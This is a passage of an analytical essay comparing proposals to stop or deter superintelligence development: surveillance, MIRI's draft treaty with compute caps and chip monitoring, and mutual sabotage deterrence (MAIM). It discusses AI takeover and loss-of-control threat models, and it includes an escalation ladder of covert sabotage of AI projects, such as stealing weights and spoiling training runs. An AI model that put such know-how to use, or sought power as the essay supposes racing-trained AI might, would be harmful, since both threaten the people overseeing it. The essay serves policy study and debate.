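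Bostrom supposes that the system would cost about $140 per person per year and calculates that it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global output. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year, which was under 1% of world output at purchasing power parity (adjusted for differences in local prices) but slightly over 1% at market exchange rates. Either way, cost would probably not be the main obstacle.

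Bostrom's panopticon is less relevant to a halt on AI than it first appears, because he designed it for dangers that come from individuals. He classes a race to build superintelligence with the dangers that come from powerful actors with incentives to take terrible risks, and he doubts that domestic surveillance would help much with these. Surveillance might make treaties easier to verify, but strong social control has also helped states fight their bloodiest wars, and a government building AI in secret would control its own surveillance system. The panopticon would become more relevant if algorithmic progress continued until a forbidden project needed only a few dozen chips, because individuals could then do what only large organisations can do today.

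Bostrom's argument supports policing only for acts that a very large majority of the population strongly condemns, and frontier AI development is nowhere near that widely condemned. He also says that a society would need years to build such a system, so it might have to do so before the danger was obvious and then leave most of it unused. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", a risk even if nobody intends to activate the system. To reduce the risk, he suggests requiring several independent parties to approve any use of the system and revealing only the information that each decision needs.

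Bostrom describes a possibility and does not recommend building it. He gives a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, leaves most of the reasons against them for others to weigh, and does not judge which side is stronger. Readers often miss this. For example, in the discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critic who had written of "Bostrom's plan" as a universal remedy admitted that the wording was sloppy.

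### Conquest before policing

The obvious objection is that one state would have to conquer the rest of the world, or threaten it into surrender, before it could enforce a halt. Bostrom doesn't explain how that would happen. He writes that, for his hypothesis, it would be enough in theory for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in a dire emergency. He doesn't claim that such a superpower is likely to arise or would behave well.

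Goertzel accepted the objection. He said a nanny would require either one party to install it without asking permission or much closer cooperation between the most powerful governments than existed in 2011. He found both conceivable, and expected cooperation to become easier as the risks grew clearer to world leaders. He also said the world was moving, unevenly, towards greater unity, which would be hard to argue now.

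Turchin argues that dominance needn't lead to war. A state that could clearly disarm its rival might force it to capitulate and accept inspections, and he describes a takeover through informational dominance as "almost peaceful". He concedes that the rival might want a credible demonstration first. It's hard to see how a state could show that it can disarm a nuclear power without starting to do so or revealing the method, which the rival would then try to counter. If the state had overestimated its advantage, Turchin says, the result could be a world war.

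He calls the plan potentially dangerous and immoral, and says he is describing the most logical course for a hypothetical rational agent, not recommending it. He would much prefer a United Nations committee for the prevention of global risks, but thinks one unlikely without a visible threat such as a pandemic or an approaching asteroid. Yet he ends by saying the plan could be humanity's only chance of stopping a hostile superintelligence. His case therefore depends on every alternative failing, and he gives the alternatives only a few paragraphs.

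Turchin and colleagues offer a milder version, in which most of the world unites peacefully and uses force only against the remaining "rogue states". Elsewhere they suggest that military coalitions like the one that invaded Iraq in 2003 could enforce a ban in smaller countries. That example is unfortunate, because the coalition went to war over weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have. Still, this version is much more plausible than one state subduing all the others, since great powers acting together can already coerce small ones. But if the great powers agree to a halt, none of them needs a decisive advantage over the rest, so the plan no longer involves a takeover by one state.

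## The case for a treaty enforced by states without new AI

If the great powers agreed to a halt, they might be able to enforce it on everyone else with the strength they already have. The most complete plan is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that tracks AI chips and limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model. The coalition would rely on satellites, spies and inspectors, with ordinary weapons as a last resort.

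### From a magazine article to a treaty

In 2021 Yudkowsky told Ngo that monitoring strict enough to work was politically impossible, but two years later he called for it in TIME magazine. His article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), urged governments to shut down all large clusters of GPUs, cap the computing power used to train any AI system, and lower the cap as methods improved. These limits would apply to everyone, including armed forces. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he thought the members should be willing to destroy it by airstrike. He wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that made large training runs less likely, and he ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear war. He hadn't become more hopeful, and wrote that he and his partner would consider such a change of policy a miracle.

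The ranking makes sense if uncontrolled AI would kill everyone, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. It is much less obvious to someone who thinks the chance of extinction is a few percent and that an airstrike on a nuclear power would probably start a war.

Yudkowsky and Soares defended that premise in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the book's website, explains that members of both houses of Congress had asked what legislation would help. The institute admitted that its people were not policy experts and offered a sketch of a treaty, which the November report presents in full, with commentary and historical precedents for each article. *An international treaty to implement a global compute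 cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium on AI development above a certain amount of computation.

The treaty is milder than the article. It has no passage about accepting a nuclear exchange, although a footnote compares the danger of a single superintelligence built outside the treaty to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange. Airstrikes are still possible, but only under certain conditions.

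### Who would decide

An Executive Council would run the coalition, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. Both would have to agree to any decision. A technical body under the council would employ the specialists, keep the registers of chips and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency its director could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

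Other countries could join the coalition without a seat on the council. They could keep AI chips under supervision, while the coalition would deny chips and chip-making machines to countries that stayed out. Scher and colleagues expect the combined influence of the two leading powers to bring in nearly every other country. Abecassis, one of the drafters, describes the arrangement as a defensive military coalition and compares it with alliances that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. Taiwan is especially difficult because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it. The drafters suggest copying Taiwan's position on nuclear weapons. It isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors.

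The council's need for consensus weakens the treaty where mistrust is greatest. Any member could request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, but the council would have to approve it unanimously, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. The proposal seems to accept this. It assumes that each power will run its own intelligence effort against the other, and it would give both everything the technical body collects. Between the two leading powers, then, the treaty would work much like the nuclear arms agreements of the Cold War, in which each side watched the other and could leave if it lost confidence. The United States left the one on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating.

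### The limits on training and chips

The treaty would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could watch the run and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. Anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without permission.

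These limits are below the 2025 frontier. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train, so nobody could train another model like it, though people could keep using existing copies. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model to pass 10²⁵, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴, and developers had released many of them for anyone to download. Nobody can recall those copies, so the treaty would instead cap further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP to prevent large modifications.

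Outsiders can't easily see how much computation someone has done, so the treaty would also restrict chips. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be at a declared, monitored site. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors would check that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones, and would have the chips switched off if they couldn't tell.

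A rough calculation shows how the two limits work together. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If a real training run achieves half of that, sixteen chips would do 8×10¹⁵ operations a second and reach 10²² operations in about two weeks. They would need about four years to reach 10²⁴, while ten thousand chips would need less than three days.

Scher and colleagues' times are half as long because they assume numbers stored in 8 bits, which a chip processes twice as fast. The treaty would count every 8-bit operation in full, so a cheat using the faster format would reach the limit sooner. The table shows both sets of times beside the dates by which the drafters want governments to have found every cluster above a given size.

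| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP (16-bit) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (16-bit) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (8-bit) | All larger clusters found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 weeks | 4 years | 2 years | year 2 |
| 100 | 2.3 days | 7½ months | 117 days | day 100 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 hours | 23 days | 12 days | day 10 |
| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | 1.2 days | day 1 |

The dates closely match the 8-bit times, so a cluster just above one of these sizes would come under monitoring shortly before it could finish a forbidden run. Larger clusters could finish before monitoring begins. For example, governments would have until day 100 to find a cluster of 900 chips, which could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 13 days. This is probably tolerable, because even a single run lasting all 100 days would total about 8×10²⁴ FLOP, less than GPT-4 took. The larger worry is a cluster that stays hidden for years. The treaty's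 text also conflicts with this timetable, since it gives states 120 days to gather every covered cluster into declared sites, while the appendix allows two years to find the smallest.

All these figures depend on the methods of 2025. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling by two-thirds each year, then after four years a legal run of just under 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve what took about 8×10²⁵ FLOP at the start. That is eight times the 10²⁵ FLOP level that GPT-4 was the first model to pass.

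### The limits on research

The treaty would therefore restrict research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, into training spread across many sites, and into faster or more efficient AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban. Governments would have to prevent the funding, teaching and publication of banned research, as well as experiments. Research on a particular use of AI, such as medical diagnosis, could continue if it didn't make AI more capable in general.

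The nearest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen worked it out. Courts never settled whether that rule violates the right to free speech. The government sued the magazine *The Progressive* in 1979 over an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. A similar rule for machine learning would affect many more people, and much of what they know is already public.

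Scher later listed 28 ways of checking that nobody was doing banned research. Governments could pay informants, as the American financial regulator has done, giving them more than $2 billion since 2010. They could also station full-time auditors in AI companies, as the United States does at nuclear power plants, or try to catch researchers with fake job offers from secret projects. Scher says some of the 28 methods aren't ready to use and others may prove undesirable.

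### From diplomacy to force

Suppose the United States suspected another member of hiding a cluster. It would notify that government, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the explanation was unconvincing, the United States could ask the council for an inspection, and the government would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's approval. If the council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, require the country to give up its chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

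A treaty member could attack an AI project by sabotaging it through hacking, seizing its chips or bombing the building, but only with credible evidence that somebody was trying to build superintelligence or was about to. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would also have to explain publicly what it was attacking and why, limit the harm to civilians, and stop once the danger had ended. It could not use the attack to take territory or change a government.

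A member could act without the council's permission, and the council would review the action afterwards. This differs from the precedent the drafters cite, Chapter VII of the UN Charter, under which the Security Council decides whether to act. If the consensus rule also applied to reviews, neither the United States nor China could be found at fault without its own agreement. Members would promise not to retaliate for an attack that followed the treaty's rules or treat it as aggression, but countries outside the treaty would not be bound by that promise.

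A country that left the treaty would still be bound by the ban. It would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its covered chips and chip-making equipment, and it would remain open to attack if it began a forbidden project. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, and the withdrawal terms are meant to make that harder to repeat.

### Why existing means might be enough

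Scher and colleagues believe that the treaty would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it at once. In their view, states can already find large AI projects by reading sales records, interviewing the technicians who build data centres, photographing sites from space and looking for unusual electricity use. Most AI chips are in a fairly small number of large buildings, and a few companies make nearly all new AI chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

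The drafters' examples of enforcement come mostly from the Middle East. The Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly an American and Israeli weapon, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In 1998 a bombing campaign followed Iraq's refusal to cooperate with weapons inspectors. The drafters concede that a precedent shows only that governments can take such action, not that it will work. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, so these cases provide little evidence about attacking a country that has them.

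In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, Abecassis argues that sabotaging AI projects would tend to delay them rather than stop them, noting that even Stuxnet probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. He therefore prefers to draw the line early, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the gathering of many chips in one place, which other states can observe. The treaty follows this approach by moving chips into a few declared sites, where they would be easier to watch and easier to disable if a country violated the treaty.

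The drafters judge that the treaty would suffice, but they describe what could prove them wrong. A better training method could undermine the treaty, especially if it arrived suddenly. A different approach to AI might need few chips, or no specialised ones. Since OpenAI's o-series, developers have also improved results by having a finished model do more computation on each question, which a limit on training doesn't cover. If companies had already trained a system that was dangerous to run, inspectors would have to monitor what people did with AI as well as how they built it, which the drafters admit would be more invasive. Chips could also spread more widely, and governments could build secret data centres. Scher and colleagues thought large secret sites probably didn't exist in 2025.

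Automated research may be the most pressing of these problems. In August 2025 the drafters judged that existing systems weren't clearly able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. But in 2026 Scher wrote that by the time any agreement took effect, AI would probably be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it. The treaty might then have to control the running of AI from the start, which the drafters had hoped to avoid.

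The tools for checking declared chips aren't finished either. Scher and Thiergart found in 2024 that most of the methods they studied needed years of development, though inspectors inside data centres could often replace them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for tamper-resistant controls built into chips. Until these tools are ready, the treaty would need inspectors on site in countries that may not want them. In a talk about the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledged that it is hard to tell harmless uses of AI from dangerous ones.

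### Political will and the danger of tyranny

The most common objection is that governments won't agree. Scher and colleagues accept that in 2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to do so. They reply that leaders who understood the danger would act, because even a 10% chance of extinction is far more risk than governments tolerate from nuclear power stations. MIRI adds that many policies gain political support suddenly, and that a crisis, a near miss or a popular movement might create it for a treaty.

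That is true, but it would be equally true of a policy that never won support. The stronger part of the reply is a plan to reach a treaty in stages. The United States and China would first jointly promise not to use AI for certain purposes, such as first-strike cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking chips at home. Next they would open secure lines between officials, exchange confidential reports on their most powerful systems and announce large training runs in advance. After that they would negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them, and other countries would join the final agreement. The first stage would build on a 2024 agreement between the two countries that restricts AI control over nuclear weapons. Trump's opposition to any control on superintelligence rules out the third stage for now.

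The staged plan fits badly with the need for speed. The drafters say the treaty would work if governments adopted it soon, but they model its approach on arms control and note that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated intermittently for nine years before signing the 1991 START treaty. Preparing early would help, because a draft and tested inspection methods would be ready if a crisis changed leaders' minds.

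Another objection is that the controls could help a government oppress people. The drafters agree that officials could misuse a system that concentrates computing, monitors training and tracks researchers. But they argue that carrying on as now is far riskier, because an aligned superintelligence could give unrivalled power to whoever controlled it, which might be between one and ten people. They also point out that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They suggest limiting abuse through narrow legal powers, public reporting and shared control between countries.

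The comparison is less convincing from the drafters than it would be from others, because it assumes a superintelligence that obeys its owners, and they don't expect anyone to be able to build one soon. They think extinction is more likely, which is a different reason to accept the controls. For someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away or impossible, the danger of a tiny group using it to rule the world is remote, while the treaty would restrict people's liberty at once.

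The drafters' stronger answer is that the limits would leave ordinary people mostly alone. Few individuals own 16 H100s, and a household computer falls far below that limit. If AI methods kept improving, home computers would eventually become dangerous, and a government enforcing the halt would have to watch everyone's. The research restrictions are partly meant to prevent this. Scher and colleagues doubt that such surveillance would be possible and are certain that it would be wrong. They would therefore restrict a fairly small number of researchers now to avoid something closer to Bostrom's panopticon later. Scher thinks the penalties for researchers who broke the rules could plausibly include prison, and the drafters suggest that states might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

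### An answer to the dilemma, in part

The treaty avoids much of the dilemma about weak AI because it relies on political power. Yudkowsky asked why, if weak AI could end the danger, people weren't already ending it without AI. The treaty's drafters answer that governments have the means but haven't agreed to use them. If they are right, enforcement needs no new AI, and the enforcing state doesn't have to build the kind of system it forbids. Some software would help, for example by screening companies' code for banned research, but human inspectors could do at least part of that work.

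The answer is partial because it assumes that the United States and China both want the halt. Together they might pressure a reluctant third country into joining, or stop it by force. Neither has comparable power over the other, and the treaty does not create it, even though the drafters fear that leaders on either side might someday choose to build superintelligence.

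## The case for deterrence by mutual sabotage

MIRI's treaty works only if the United States and China both want a halt. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and former Scale AI CEO Alexandr Wang assume that neither country will trust the other enough for that. They expect each power to restrain the other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that might let it dominate the world. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which either side could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

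The paper is partly a forecast and partly advice. Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already describes the superpowers' situation, and they suggest how to keep the standoff stable. They deny that they are calling for attacks on other countries' data centres, and compare themselves with the analysts who wrote about MAD without wanting a nuclear war. But they also advise states to develop more cyberattacks for sabotaging AI projects. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, complained that the paper doesn't clearly separate the forecast from the advice. A reader who defended the paper in the comments granted that it could have been clearer.

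### Why a rival would sabotage

A US government project to build superintelligence would threaten China's survival whether or not the United States kept control of the system. If it lost control, China might perish along with everyone else. If it kept control, it could invent weapons faster than China could respond, perhaps including sensors that find every missile submarine or defences that stop a retaliatory strike. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore doubt that China's leaders would wait to see which happened. The same reasoning applies to Russia, and to the United States if China took the lead.

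This argument has an advantage over MIRI's because it doesn't require anyone to settle the question of alignment first. Leaders have a reason to stop a rival from building superintelligence whether they expect it to obey its makers or kill them.

The rival's fear depends on the size of the gap between the two countries. Hendrycks and colleagues think an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves, could widen that gap very quickly. They imagine a system that does world-class research at a hundred times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of work would fit into a year, and a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

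Wildeford and Delaney were not convinced that such a gap would open. In 2025 they put China only about six months behind and thought it could probably steal American models. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, with years of testing and manufacturing between a discovery and a usable weapon. He therefore expects no single moment to give anyone a chance to rule the world.

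In September 2025, Hendrycks answered his critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, written with Adam Khoja. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that most leading AI companies are planning for automated research, and say that governments can't stake their security on the companies being wrong. That is a good reason for governments to worry, though it doesn't show that the companies are right. MAIM also depends on how fast the recursion runs. If it took days, rivals would have no time to react, and if it took decades, they could keep up without sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections fall in between, at months to years, but these are conjecture because nobody has yet seen a complete recursion.

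The historical evidence that Hendrycks and colleagues offer is weaker than it looks. They note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided not to, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

### The ladder

Sabotage could take many forms, and Hendrycks and colleagues arrange them in an example of an "escalation ladder", a sequence of steps from mild to severe:

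1. Espionage: reading developers' messages and getting into their phones and offices.
2. Covert sabotage: stealing a model's weights, quietly spoiling its training, or making its chips fail more often.
3. Overt sabotage: deleting code, or openly hacking data centres and the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attack on data centres or power plants.
5. Wider hostilities: attacks on many data centres, or threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

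Hendrycks and colleagues think states will rarely need to go beyond hacking. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so sabotage could pass for an ordinary failure. If hacking failed, missiles could still reach any data centre above ground. They estimate that an underground one would take three to five times as long to build and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, but they don't show how they reached these figures.

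Several measures are meant to stop the ladder from leading to war. Each side should say in advance how it would respond to which actions, so that the other doesn't mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of something larger. Governments should put big data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles. They should also allow enough inspection to show which facilities only run chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, speculatively, that an AI system could do the inspecting and report only whether a site was breaking the rules, because a human inspector would take the other side's secrets home.

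### How it differs from a halt

No single power enforces MAIM. Each state watches its own rivals and acts for its own safety, and no council decides what counts as a violation. States can keep building AI as long as nobody bids for dominance, which in practice mostly means attempting a recursion. Hendrycks and colleagues write that their measures "do not halt but stabilize progress". They don't want the standoff to last for decades, and they hope it will end with the great powers jointly supervising a slow recursion and sharing the benefits.

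MAIM also handles the enforcer's own compliance more simply than a halt enforced by a single power, which would have to restrain itself. Under MAIM, each side refrains because the other might attack. The threat relies on spies, hackers and missiles, which already exist, so nobody has to build dangerous AI to enforce it.

The plan is more like the treaty in how it treats weaker actors. The great powers would track AI chips and keep both the chips and the weights of the most dangerous models away from terrorists and small hostile states.

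Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid, and because states will break treaties that aren't backed by the threat of force. But MIRI's treaty isn't voluntary, and it allows force. The two plans differ instead on how early to draw the line and whether the great powers have to agree on it first.

### Drawing the line

To deter a rival, a state has to make clear which act it won't tolerate, detect it, and be able and willing to respond with harm that outweighs the rival's gain. The rival must also believe it will be safe if it complies. Abecassis, in an essay for MIRI that draws on earlier work by Mazarr, divides most of these requirements into seven conditions and concludes that MAIM fails several of them.

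His main objection is to the red line. The original paper does not define "destabilizing" projects, though Hendrycks later gave the example of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated research. Abecassis thinks that is about as late as anyone could react. A state could also approach the line by "salami slicing", automating a little more each month so that no single step justified an attack. An earlier line based only on dangerous abilities would be hard to draw, because a model that gets better at ordinary programming also gets better at AI research, and developers can improve a model considerably after training it.

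Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have suggested that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows how destructive the attack would have to be, but nobody has brought down the American power grid. Delaney gives a similar example in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). It is unclear what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia is probably more careful than it would be if its jets faced no risk of being shot down.

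So vagueness alone doesn't defeat MAIM. But the cyberattack example works against Hendrycks and Khoja, because hacking power plants is on the third rung of their own escalation ladder. If vague American threats have kept foreign hackers away from the grid, they may also keep China from attacking power plants. Vagueness also works best when both sides can see what is happening, and it is much harder to track how much of a company's research its software is doing than it is for NATO to track a jet on radar.

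Hendrycks and Khoja don't rule out drawing the line earlier, at the manufacture or stockpiling of chips, as Abecassis prefers. They say that the inspections MAIM encourages would help states commit to earlier lines if drawing the line at a recursion turned out to be too late. This answers the objection about timing, but it also turns MAIM into something close to a halt.

### Seeing the line crossed

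Jason Ross Arnold focuses on visibility in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine Hendrycks edits. Arnold argues that states will find it harder to observe each other's progress reliably than MAIM's supporters admit, and that a sudden jump in AI ability could catch them off guard. Wildeford and Delaney add that even a government that could see a rival's model might misjudge how dangerous it was.

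Even when a data centre is in plain view, observers need to find out what its occupants are doing. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is easy for now, since one undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone would let spies into most AI companies. Their plan would keep it fairly easy by asking companies for enough security to keep out well-financed terrorists but not the best foreign intelligence services.

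A leader that tolerated spying would be giving up part of its lead in return for stability, because spies who can see what a company is doing can often copy its work as well. The reader who defended the paper accepts this and even counts theft as a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap. An American government that wants to win is unlikely to accept that trade.

Hendrycks and colleagues also expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, since a state would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja partly answer this objection by describing deterrence as a route from spying to formal verification. Espionage might justify a first threat, which might then lead to a first inspection. But if companies improved their security before inspections began, neither side would have much evidence of what the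 other was doing.

Leaders have to interpret the facts as well as know them. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that current methods will lead to superintelligence. They might watch an American recursion closely and still not think it worth attacking.

### Making the threat believable

Abecassis has further reasons for thinking that sabotage would only delay a determined state. Developers check a model constantly during training, so they could notice the damage and go back to a saved copy. They could cut the power to stop malicious code from spreading through their chips, which may be of different types and belong to different companies. In the war games he has seen, the players representing the American and Chinese governments often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides kept going more slowly. He admits that this is a limited sample,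 and players' choices are weak evidence of what governments would do, but there is no better evidence.

Mazarr says that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Delaney says that even one strike would be dangerous, because the United States apparently couldn't be sure that a Chinese long-range missile was non-nuclear. American officers might assume that a missile aimed at a data centre in Texas carried a nuclear warhead.

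Hendrycks and Khoja reasonably argue that sabotage could work without destroying every chip, because frontier AI depends on a few enormous sites and on supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. They also argue that MAIM would be useful even if it failed to stop a race. A state that expected sabotage would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow its progress, and its refusal to negotiate would confirm its intentions to everyone else.

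Willingness to sabotage is harder to establish. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States could deter sabotage by promising massive retaliation, and its 2018 nuclear policy already hinted at a nuclear response to severe cyberattacks. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state fighting for its existence will accept great risks, and that norms change, since MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Both points may be right, but they don't show that China would attack first if doing so risked its own destruction. Their reply also doesn't address Mazarr's point that a side that reached superintelligence before the attack came could prevent it.

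The comparison with MAD is the weakest part of the original paper. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made MAD work, such as certainty about who launched an attack and weapons that survive to strike back, and find that MAIM lacks or may lack all of them. Hendrycks and Khoja now say that the comparison was only a teaching aid. MAIM relies on preemptive attacks, like those the United States has made on Iran's nuclear programme, rather than on retaliation. It therefore doesn't need weapons that survive a first strike, and sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody learns who did it.

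Hendrycks and Khoja are right that repeated failures stop a project no matter who causes them. But they also expect early sabotage to show the rival that it has gone too far. A company that blames bad luck for its ruined training run won't get that warning, and the original paper recommends covert attacks partly because they look like bad luck. A state could use quiet sabotage to slow a rival or open sabotage to warn it, but the same attack can't easily do both. Hendrycks and Khoja don't address this conflict.

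Delaney has tried to quantify the whole argument. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect a sole American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that China will then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. Their product is about 25%, which he gives as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. But the second step already includes that delay, so on his own definitions the chance should be about 42%, and 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down. All three inputs are one analyst's judgement, and a six-month delay falls far short of a lasting standoff.

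### What a state gains by complying

A threat deters only if giving in is better than defying it. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published within weeks of the original paper, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that a state threatened with sabotage would be better off giving in. A state that stops its own AI programme loses it, while a state that carries on risks the same loss but has a chance of finishing before anyone sabotages the programme.

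MAIM's supporters can say that a complying state gives up only the intelligence recursion and keeps the rest of its AI, which is worth a great deal. Under Hendrycks and Khoja's proposal, a defiant state would also risk losing more than its project, because other states could escalate until they were threatening things unrelated to AI. Abecassis anticipated this argument. He argues that sabotage alone is too weak to outweigh the prize of world dominance, so the plan would come to depend on punishment, which is more likely to end in war.

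If the line is vague, even a state that means to comply may fear an attack, because it can't be sure its rival agrees that it is complying. Rehman and colleagues predicted that each side would study the other with something close to paranoia, in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would bring this danger, with or without MAIM. That is partly true, because a frightened state might attack even if nobody had published a theory about it. But they also defend vague lines as useful, without explaining how those lines would reassure a state that wanted to comply.

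*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that in any such system someone may not have heard of it. As far as Mazarr can tell, neither the American nor the Chinese government thinks in these terms yet. American officials assume that they are ahead and will stay there, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Abecassis asks why, if MAIM is already the default, nobody has seen threats or sabotage beyond export controls. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence services routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks. They do, but an attack prepared in secret doesn't deter a rival until the rival learns of it.

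Since that reply, RAND researchers have proposed alternatives. Mazarr wants the two governments to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making American AI harder to disrupt, which is nearly the opposite of what MAIM requires.

### How long the standoff could last

MAIM depends on frontier AI needing huge, visible and vulnerable data centres. As chips and methods improve, a dangerous project will need fewer of these data centres, so *Against racing to AGI* concludes that the arrangement would probably be temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja accept a time limit and hope only to hold off superintelligence for some years, until states have built a verification system that can replace mutual vulnerability.

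Those years could give researchers time to work on alignment, but it is uncertain whether they would be well spent. *Against racing to AGI* warns that competition would continue during the standoff, and that each state would want AI that strongly favoured its own side while it policed its rivals. Training AI this way might encourage it to seek power.

The plan's ending is also hard to reconcile with its beginning. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary pause because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They also say that losing control of a fast recursion is highly likely, yet they hope the same governments will supervise a recursion together. A slow, shared one would be safer, but each government would have to trust that the other wasn't running a faster one elsewhere, and inspectors who could guarantee that could also have verified the pause.

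## The case for staying ahead and stopping only rivals

MIRI's treaty and MAIM both treat the United States and China as near-equals who must either agree or hold each other in check. Other writers want a coalition of democracies, led by the United States, to pull clearly ahead and deal with other countries from a position of strength. The coalition would keep building frontier AI, while its rivals would have to stop competing.

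### The entente

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave this idea its best-known form in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Most of the essay is about the good that AI could do, but one passage discusses how democracies could stay ahead of their rivals. There he recommended an "entente", a term that RAND also uses, according to the physicist Max Tegmark in *The AGI Entente Delusion*.

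The democracies would secure their own supply of chips, build better AI quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from their adversaries. They would use the resulting AI to gain military superiority as a stick, and offer more and more countries a share of AI's benefits as a carrot, in return for support. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that gave other countries civilian nuclear technology. He hoped the remaining adversaries would become so isolated that they would be better off accepting the same bargain than competing.

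He didn't say what limit those countries would have to observe, or how anyone would check. The entente is a plan for gaining the power to enforce a halt, and it leaves enforcement for later. The precedent also includes a failure. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian reactor with American heavy water, both supplied for peaceful purposes. It may be just as hard to share AI's benefits without sharing the ability to build more AI.

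### A lead as a safety margin

Leopold Aschenbrenner had made a longer case four months earlier in *Situational Awareness*. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, and OpenAI fired him in April 2024 after he raised security concerns, according to a course page from Aalborg University. He expected AGI to lead to vastly superhuman AI within about a year, as the EA Forum's *Summary of Situational Awareness* explains, and thought whoever got there first would have a decisive military advantage. He thought China could still win and feared that its victory would make totalitarian rule permanent.

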